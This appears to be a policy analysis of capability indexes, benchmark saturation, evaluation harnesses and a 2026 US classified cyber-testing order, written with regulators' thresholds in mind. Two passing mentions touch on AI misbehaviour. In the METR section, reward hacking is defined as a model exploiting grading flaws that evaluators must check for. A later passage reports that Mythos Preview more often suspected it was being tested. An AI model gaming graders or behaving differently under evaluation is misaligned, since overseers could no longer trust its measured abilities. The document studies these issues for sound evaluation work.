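Results often conflict. If a third model scored 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI, the two scores would imply capabilities of 150 and 145. Ho and colleagues choose the values that minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, which here gives about 145.6. The estimate is much closer to the ARC-AGI value because a model at 150 would be expected to score 72% on ARC-AGI, 24 points above the actual score, while the expected WeirdML score for a model at 145.6 is only nine points below the actual one.

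Nobody knows the benchmarks' difficulties in advance, so the method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible combinations. This was enough because many models had been tested on some of the same benchmarks. They left out any model with three or fewer results. The method does not use release dates or training compute, so a rising trend in the results does not come from an assumption that newer or larger models are better.

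The equation determines only the relative distances between models, so Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

Because benchmarks of different difficulty share one scale, Epoch can add hard tests and drop saturated ones without starting the index over. But it recalculates all the scores together, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier Epoch dataset and 153.06 in the September 2026 dataset. Epoch may also change the models that anchor the scale. A law that set its threshold at an ECI of 155 would therefore need to specify a version of the index, or a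 routine update could bring a company under the rules.

### When a new high score is a record

Some differences at the top of the index are smaller than its margin of error. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, has a score of 142.67, with a 90% interval from 140.92 to 143.72. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released the following March, has a score of 144.63, with an interval from 142.62 to 147.29. The intervals overlap, so o1 could have been the more capable model.

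A regulator could require a minimum gap that depends on the uncertainty of both scores. Let *a* be the distance from the old record up to the top of its interval, and *b* the distance from the new score down to the bottom of its interval. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the new model is better with about 95% probability when

*new score − old score > √(a² + b²)*

For o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, *a* is 1.05 and *b* is 2.01, so the required gap is 2.27 points. The actual gap is 1.96 points, which corresponds to a probability of about 92%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall slightly short of the requirement.

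A rule that compares each new high with the previous one works badly. Only one of the 12 new highs after o1-mini passes, because companies release improved models so often that each step is small. The regulator would have recognised no record after o1, although the top score rose by almost 20 points. It is better to compare each model with the last *confirmed* record, so that small steps add up.

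| New high score | ECI | Last confirmed record | Gap | Gap required | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 142.67 | o1-mini | 6.03 | 2.23 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.63 | o1 | 1.96 | 2.27 | No |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.06 | o1 | 4.39 | 2.02 | Yes |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 147.51 | o3 | 0.45 | 2.12 | No |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.00 | o3 | 2.94 | 1.45 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.29 | GPT-5 | 0.29 | 1.41 | No |
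| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.06 | GPT-5 | 3.06 | 1.78 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.07 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.01 | 2.84 | No |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.22 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.16 | 3.21 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 158.55 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.49 | 3.16 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 161.71 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.16 | 3.85 | No |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.48 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.93 | 4.14 | No |

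This version confirms five records in 18 months. A cruder rule, which requires only that the new model's interval not overlap the last confirmed record's, gives the same five. The drawback is that improvements can be recognised late. GPT-5.2 Pro was probably better than Gemini 3 Pro, but under the rule there would have been no new record until GPT-5.4 Pro arrived 12 weeks later.

The rule may also be too strict for the newest models. Epoch treats the scores of its two anchor models as exact, so the intervals for models well above 150 include uncertainty about the scale itself. An error that raised Claude Fable 5's score would probably raise GPT-5.4 Pro's too, but the formula wrongly treats these errors as independent. Epoch's current method produces many plausible versions of the whole ranking, so a regulator could avoid this problem by calculating the share of versions in which the new model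 is ahead.

Requiring 95% confidence puts the burden of proof on the regulator. That might be fair before a costly duty takes effect, but it suits the EU's definition poorly, because that definition covers models that *match* the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them. The regulator could instead presume that a model matches the record unless the data show with 95% confidence that it is worse. The same arithmetic, applied to Epoch's September data, puts seven models in the leading group: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro, and the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 4.8 falls just outside. This approach would define "the most advanced" models without an arbitrary number of points.

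The burden of proof also affects how much testing a company wants. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an interval of more than 17 points, from 140.52 to 157.77. A company benefits from such uncertainty if the regulator has to prove that its model beats the record, so it has a reason to publish few results. If the company has to prove that its model is behind, it benefits from more testing.

### Fourteen points a year

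Epoch found in September that the top score among reasoning models had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score among models without reasoning training rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. These periods overlap, so the comparison is between two kinds of model as well as two periods.

Ho and colleagues found that progress among the best models of any kind nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. However, their method also produced false positives 38% of the time on average when they tested it on simulated data with no acceleration. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Most of the other evidence supports this acceleration, including a similar speed-up in time horizons, but a regulator should not trigger a duty based on such a signal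 alone.

A more basic objection to measuring speed this way is that equal steps on the index may not be equal increases in capability. A forum essay, *General capability*, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. If that is right, the comparison of 14 points with 6 depends partly on those assumptions. The order of the models depends on them much less, so the objection applies less to using the index to identify records.

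The latest scores are close to the trend. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's trend line gives about 166 for late September 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index. At 14 points a year, the record rises about seven points between the six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, so a threshold set at the leaders' level would be well behind them by the next update.

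### Average overall, dangerous in one field

GPT-6 Astra holds the overall record, but its scores differ considerably by subject. It scores a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If a rule had required extra tests of software skills only for the overall record holder, it would have applied to GPT-6 Astra but not to Claude Fable 5.1, which scores higher on software engineering.

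Replacing many scores with one number inevitably loses some detail. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial, the combined score accounted for 69% of the variation between models. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of almost the same data as theirs that found a second pattern, in which models were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. The analysis's author called this pattern, which is common among Anthropic's models, "Claudiness".

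The benchmark data may omit the differences that matter most to a regulator. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could become much better at breaking into computers with little change in its general score. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to create a separate Cyber ECI, which covers some models that have no general score, including an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

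General benchmarks can also miss specialised models. Suppose a company builds Dogwood, an invented model that is excellent at designing viruses but knows little law or history. It scores 60% on MMLU-Pro. The staged procedure proposed for the EU would end testing there, and the regulator would never find out what Dogwood can do in biology. Adding other general benchmarks would not help much, because the virus design results would still be a small part of the average.

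A high score can also overstate what a model can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Developers can also train specifically for popular benchmarks, and Epoch has some evidence that those who publish their models' weights do this more aggressively.

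The best reply to these objections is that a general number is only needed to choose which models to test for particular dangers. Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds in the same way, but a capability index has an important advantage for this purpose because it measures what a model can do, regardless of how efficiently its developer trained it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, describes how Anthropic already uses an internal version of the index in its risk evaluations.

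Compute still has the advantage that a developer knows it before training. Developers could partly offset this by forecasting a new model's index score from their smaller models. Ho and colleagues' estimates for Meta's Llama models imply that ten times more compute, with unchanged methods, adds about 9 ECI points, with a range of about 7 to 11 across the three generations they studied. Better methods would raise the score further. Such a forecast could justify early notice to a regulator, but it is too rough to determine which safeguards a company must build.

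The defence works for capable general models but not for Dogwood, because a first filter is useful only if dangerous models get through it to the next stage. The separate thresholds for particular dangers that *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests would solve this, and Epoch's method for subject scores shows how to set them. The method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and recalculates a model's capability from its results in one subject. Because Epoch scales these scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, they cannot show whether models are improving faster at cybersecurity than at mathematics, but they can reveal a sudden jump by one model. Epoch has built such scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but a regulator would also need one for biology to catch Dogwood.

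## 2026: new records outrun the tests

A capability index can rank the best models only while some of its benchmarks are still too hard for them. Such benchmarks became scarce in 2026, as leading models reached the top of the scale on several of the hardest public tests and the organisations that run those tests struggled to build harder ones in time.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's trend line

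Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws later prompted the US government to set up a classified test. Its general ability was also well above what one would expect from Anthropic's earlier models.

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. In the system card (the testing report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight earlier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead of trend. Opus 4.6 had come out two months before Mythos Preview, so if Opus 4.6 was on the line, Anthropic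 made about seven months of progress at its usual rate in those two months.

Anthropic also calculated how much progress had sped up, but the result depended heavily on which model it chose as the start of the faster period. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9, if that period began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points, a factor of 4.3, if it began with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the earlier trend line, which is within the margin of error. The outcome of a rule triggered by the speed of progress would therefore have depended on the analyst's choice of starting model, and adding one more model would have changed it again. A rule triggered by the score itself would have been clearer, since Mythos Preview was plainly Anthropic's best model, but only Anthropic had the data to calculate that score.

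### The 16-hour ceiling

METR tested an early version of the model and published its result on 8 May. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR could not be more exact because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks and records how long they take. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

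*P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>k</sup>)*

where *P* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* the time the task takes a person, *h* the model's time horizon, and *k* how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. An invented model with a horizon of four hours and a *k* of 0.7 would succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

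The method needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was still too few. When a model succeeds about half the time even on the longest tasks, a handful of results determines where the curve crosses 50%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative, although the newest estimate was too noisy to take literally.

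| Model | Date published by METR | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so METR's tasks could barely separate two models that were about eight points apart on Anthropic's index. As on the ECI, some errors affect both models alike, so the overlap does not mean they were equally capable. But a company would have had a good case for disputing a new record.

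If a law had imposed a duty at a horizon of 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether either model had reached it. Both would clearly have exceeded a four-hour threshold, because even the low ends of their intervals are above that. A test near its ceiling therefore still works for a fixed threshold well below the ceiling. It works worst for a threshold that moves with the record, because the test always has the fewest tasks left at the record level.

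METR researcher Thomas Kwa had already argued in a January note (METR, 2026) that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best. If horizons double every four months, a 20% gain is only about a month of progress.

A regulator also could not have used METR's page as an official list of records. METR tells readers not to treat it as complete, and for a time it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff have to repair broken tasks and check for reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work.

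### Errors in the level and errors in the date

Even below the ceiling, time horizons are uncertain because the human times used to calculate them are uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum analysis published in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found another error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and including the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

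The speed of progress is much more certain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Errors in the level are therefore less serious for a regulator than they look. If horizons double every four months, a horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date on which models cross a threshold by just under five months. That may be tolerable for a duty to report, but it is a long time for a duty to secure a dangerous model.

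Regulators should be more careful with rules based on multiples, such as one requiring a new review whenever the record grows tenfold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

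### FrontierMath, from 5% to 97.6%

Models reached the limit of mathematics tests even faster. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of extremely difficult problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

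A hypothetical regulator wants to use Tier 4 to identify frontier models in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro has just solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in a single run. The regulator sets its threshold at 25%, nearly twice that score, so that only a clearly better model will cross it. A more cautious colleague proposes 50%.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Over 25% | Over 50% |
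|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | No | No |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Yes | Yes |

The first two scores are for the original problems. The other four, which the software vendor Vellum took from OpenAI's announcement, are for the revised set. GPT-5.4 Pro crossed the 25% line in March 2026, five months after the regulator chose it. By September all four of the newer models were above both lines, so neither line could separate one leading model from another. The regulator chose 25% only to pick out the frontier, and the number is now useless for that. If it had marked a real danger, it would still be useful, and the regulator would have more dangerous models to supervise.

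Raising the threshold would not help for long. The four scores on the revised set are consistent with 30, 36, 36 and 40 correct answers out of 41. A 90% threshold would require 37, so the two Fable models would miss it by one problem. Using the record as the threshold also stops working, because GPT-6 Astra's score leaves room for only one more correct answer. Even a far better model could beat it by at most 2.4 points, and once a model scores 100%, no later model can set a new record.

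The regulator would also have had to trust that companies had not trained on the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch keeps the other 20 secret. If access had raised OpenAI's score, its models should do worse on the secret problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the secret problems and 25% of the others, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The difference is not statistically significant, but it gives no sign of cheating. There is a strong case for keeping questions secret, but 20 are too few for a precise threshold because each is worth five percentage points.

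The choice of test also matters. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes FrontierMath Tier 4 and two other benchmarks as saturated. A review by the technology firm noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, points out that the same announcement ranks the model fourth on one general index and last on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. A regulator that had chosen Humanity's Last Exam would have found nothing remarkable about the model.

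### When the questions and the grading are faulty

A benchmark can stop being useful before any model reaches the maximum score. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, was long a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said it was no longer a useful one, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

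Seeing test problems in training raises a model's score and faulty grading lowers it, but regulators cannot assume the two errors cancel out. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, ten of which accept only the exact fix that the original programmers wrote. An excellent model solves every problem in its own way and scores 90%. A weaker model solves 82 of the other 90 and reproduces the ten original fixes from memory, so it scores 92%. A threshold of 91% would cover only the weaker model.

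Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Mythos Preview two months after OpenAI's statement. Much of that score probably reflects real skill, given the model's other results, but a regulator who had only this score could not have told how much of it came from memorization.

The same problem affects tests of dangerous abilities. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of the drop may be because the new problems are harder. Still, the model would exceed a 50% threshold on the first test but not on the second. The lower score is more relevant for judging whether a model could attack software through unpublished flaws.

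### METR's November update

On 20 November, METR released a new set of measurements intended to get past the ceiling of its earlier tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examine abilities that matter for automating AI research and conclude that these are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones. In one open-ended task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. In another, models grade philosophical arguments.

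On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Results on judgement were weaker. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

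Models are getting better at judgement as well. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A regulator can see from such ratings that models have improved, but not by how much, and experts could easily disagree about where the bar is. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

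Longer tasks let a test measure longer horizons, but they take a lot of work to build. If the record doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. A test that is adequate for a 40-hour horizon today would then need tasks of about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, a year from now. Timing three professionals on each of 20 such tasks would take 24,000 hours, about 12 years of full-time work. Evaluators therefore have to estimate more of the human times instead of measuring them, which makes the results less certain at the task lengths where a record would be set.

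There is also a dispute about how well the horizons reflect performance on ordinary work. OpenAI reported that same week that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

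These figures are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messier ones, so the gap does not prove that the time horizons are wrong. But it matters a great deal to someone writing a rule, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If a law set a threshold of 40 hours without specifying the kind of task, one side could argue that models had crossed it and the other that they would not for at least a year and a half.

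### One model on both sides of a line

Scores also depend on how thorough the elicitation is. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, show how large the effect can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its task and tools and controls what it can remember. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With the other, it kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condensed long conversations.

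| Harness | Score | Cost of the test | Over an invented threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | $26,000 | No |
| Keeps hidden reasoning | 99.9% | $19,000 | Yes |

A spending limit would not settle which result counts, because the higher score also cost less to achieve. OpenAI's announcement gives the 99.9% score, which is in the company's interest because it is selling a product. If a score above 80% brought costly regulatory duties, the company would have a reason to report the standard-harness result instead.

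The right choice depends on what the threshold is for. A regulator deciding whether a new model beats the record should test it and the record holder in the same way, or it may be comparing harnesses instead of models. If the regulator wants to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm, it should use the setup that gets the most out of that model, because a determined attacker will look for it. METR leans towards the second approach. It tries out a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish its work.

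A model's score also depends on the number of attempts. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on FrontierMath Tier 4, the model solved six problems each time, but not the same six. Counting every problem solved at least once raises its score from 13% to 17%, so a 15% threshold would have covered the model only if the rule allowed two attempts.

Repeated attempts help with only some tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single attempt at each task would succeed about half the time, while many attempts could complete up to about two-thirds of the tasks. The extra attempts help only someone who can tell which one worked, as a hacker trying to break into a computer system usually can. A patient asking for a diagnosis often cannot.

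A low score is also weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can recognise a test. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was more likely than Opus 4.6 to consider the possibility that it was being evaluated.

A workable rule would therefore have to specify the test version, the harness, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. These details go out of date quickly. If somebody publishes a better harness six months after a model's release, the model could cross the threshold without further training, when neither its developer nor the regulator has a reason to retest it.

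## June to September 2026: a classified US test for cyber capability

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on "covered frontier models", meaning models whose skill at cyber operations reaches a secret threshold. The order leaves the details of testing to the government, which keeps them classified. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced two months earlier, prompted the order because of its ability to exploit software flaws. The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

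### What the order set up

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmarking process and design a framework that developers could join voluntarily. Three departments share the work: the Treasury; the Department of War, through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency. They also have to maintain the benchmark, which at least allows for tests becoming less useful over time.

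On a literal reading of the order, the NSA's director decides where to put the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order doesn't separately name who decides that a particular model has reached the threshold, although the NSA's director is the obvious candidate.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides select together. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. For example, a company that planned to give partners access on 1 November could give the government access as early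 as 2 October. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get the model in December or not at all.

The partner stage is meant to give defenders a head start. Another part of the order directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. For a hospital, the head start reduces the harm from a model's release only if the hospital's software supplier can use the model to find and repair flaws, and the hospital can install the repairs, before criminals get the same model.

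The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create such a system lawfully. But the disclaimer covers only that section. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

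### One dangerous ability, measured directly

Biden's order and the state laws use training compute as a stand-in for danger, while Trump's order has the government test models directly for one danger. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers this a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order, because an official benchmark can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The test is certainly a better measurement, but the duty on companies is weaker, because they can decline to submit their models, whereas Biden's order required them to report.

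Four invented models show how the two kinds of threshold differ. The table assumes that the classified threshold is a score of 70%.

| Invented model | Training operations | Weights | Cyber score | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over the cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 2×10<sup>26</sup> | Private | 55% | Yes | No |
| Elm | 3×10<sup>25</sup> | Private | 80% | No | Yes |
| Hazel | 3×10<sup>25</sup> | Published | 80% | No | Yes |
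| Dogwood | 8×10<sup>24</sup> | Private | 10% | No | No |

The cyber test covers Elm and Hazel, which were trained efficiently, but not Birch, which is large but weak at hacking. Neither threshold covers Dogwood, which is excellent at designing biological viruses. The Congressional Research Service confirms in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that coverage depends on cyber capabilities. Covering Dogwood would therefore require a second benchmark, for biology, and the order does not provide for one.

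A company also loses the early warning that a compute threshold gives. It can ask about a model under development, but the answer may be out of date by release because further training or a better harness can raise the model's score. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which makes the result more accurate but leaves less time to act on it.

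### Controls arrive before the test

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Public access to both models stopped worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the secrecy of the review system. The bureau relied on an export-control power it had never before used to control access to an AI model. It first restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of "trusted partners", then lifted all the controls on 30 June.

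OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations vetted by the federal government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Commerce acted against Anthropic seven weeks before the benchmark was due, so officials were probably relying on some other judgement. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He considered the restrictions an overreaction to safety concerns that the government should have foreseen.

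The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) went further and called the result an involuntary licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, which is on the opposite side politically, reached the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A developer that has watched a rival's product become unavailable in ninety minutes has a strong reason to volunteer, although the administration can reply that it lifted the export controls after 18 days and that the order contains no penalty for a company that stays out.

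### A finished framework that the public cannot read

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been completed by the deadline. The official would not describe it, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process and the threshold. The official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

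The next day, White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were at the meeting, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. An article carried by the AI Now Institute also lists Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details. Companies the White House did not invite learned what they could from the press.

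People briefed on the meetings told reporters that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limited staff access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single office, would take part.

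If these accounts are right, the framework is much narrower than the order, which describes a threshold based on cyber capability alone. Under the framework, Hazel would no longer be covered because its developer published its weights. Elm would remain covered only if officials considered it state-of-the-art. That makes part of the test relative, like the EU's, with the same risk that a dangerous model goes unreviewed because better ones have appeared.

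*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy for the exemption for open models. According to the article, the administration is trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. Open models were also less capable than the best American ones at the time. Both are reasons to worry less about open models in general, but neither addresses the risk from a model like Hazel that has already reached the dangerous level. The framework reportedly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after their release. A restriction at that point would achieve little anyway because users would already have copies, so a review can help only before release.

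The NSA's ambitions appear to be broader. By late August the agency had a key role in the testing programme. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

### The lawsuit and the blank pages

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or its threshold. It sued the four bodies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products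 and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

The suit also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under the same order. Information sharing through GOLD EAGLE depends on liability protections that were due to expire on 30 September, so Congress had to consider extending them without having seen the programme's terms.

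The first records, totaling 132 pages, arrived within two weeks. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, received a copy and found almost all of the pages blacked out. They revealed little except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, quotes Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, who calls secret rules known only to a few powerful people "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

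The two sides then struck an agreement in September. The administration nevertheless declined to hand over the key documents, as The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It did have to supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The index lists:

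- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

The messages are the best public evidence that the review system is in use. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing partners for at least one "covered" model five weeks before the threshold was due. The earliest dates are consistent with the restricted releases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, but the index does not name a model. It also does not show whether officials had run the classified test on any model or had simply agreed with its developer that it was dangerous.

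The government's grounds for withholding the framework are also hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. One exemption it claims protects only information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national security. Either officials classified some of the framework or the White House official had described it wrongly. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim in the documents it reviewed.

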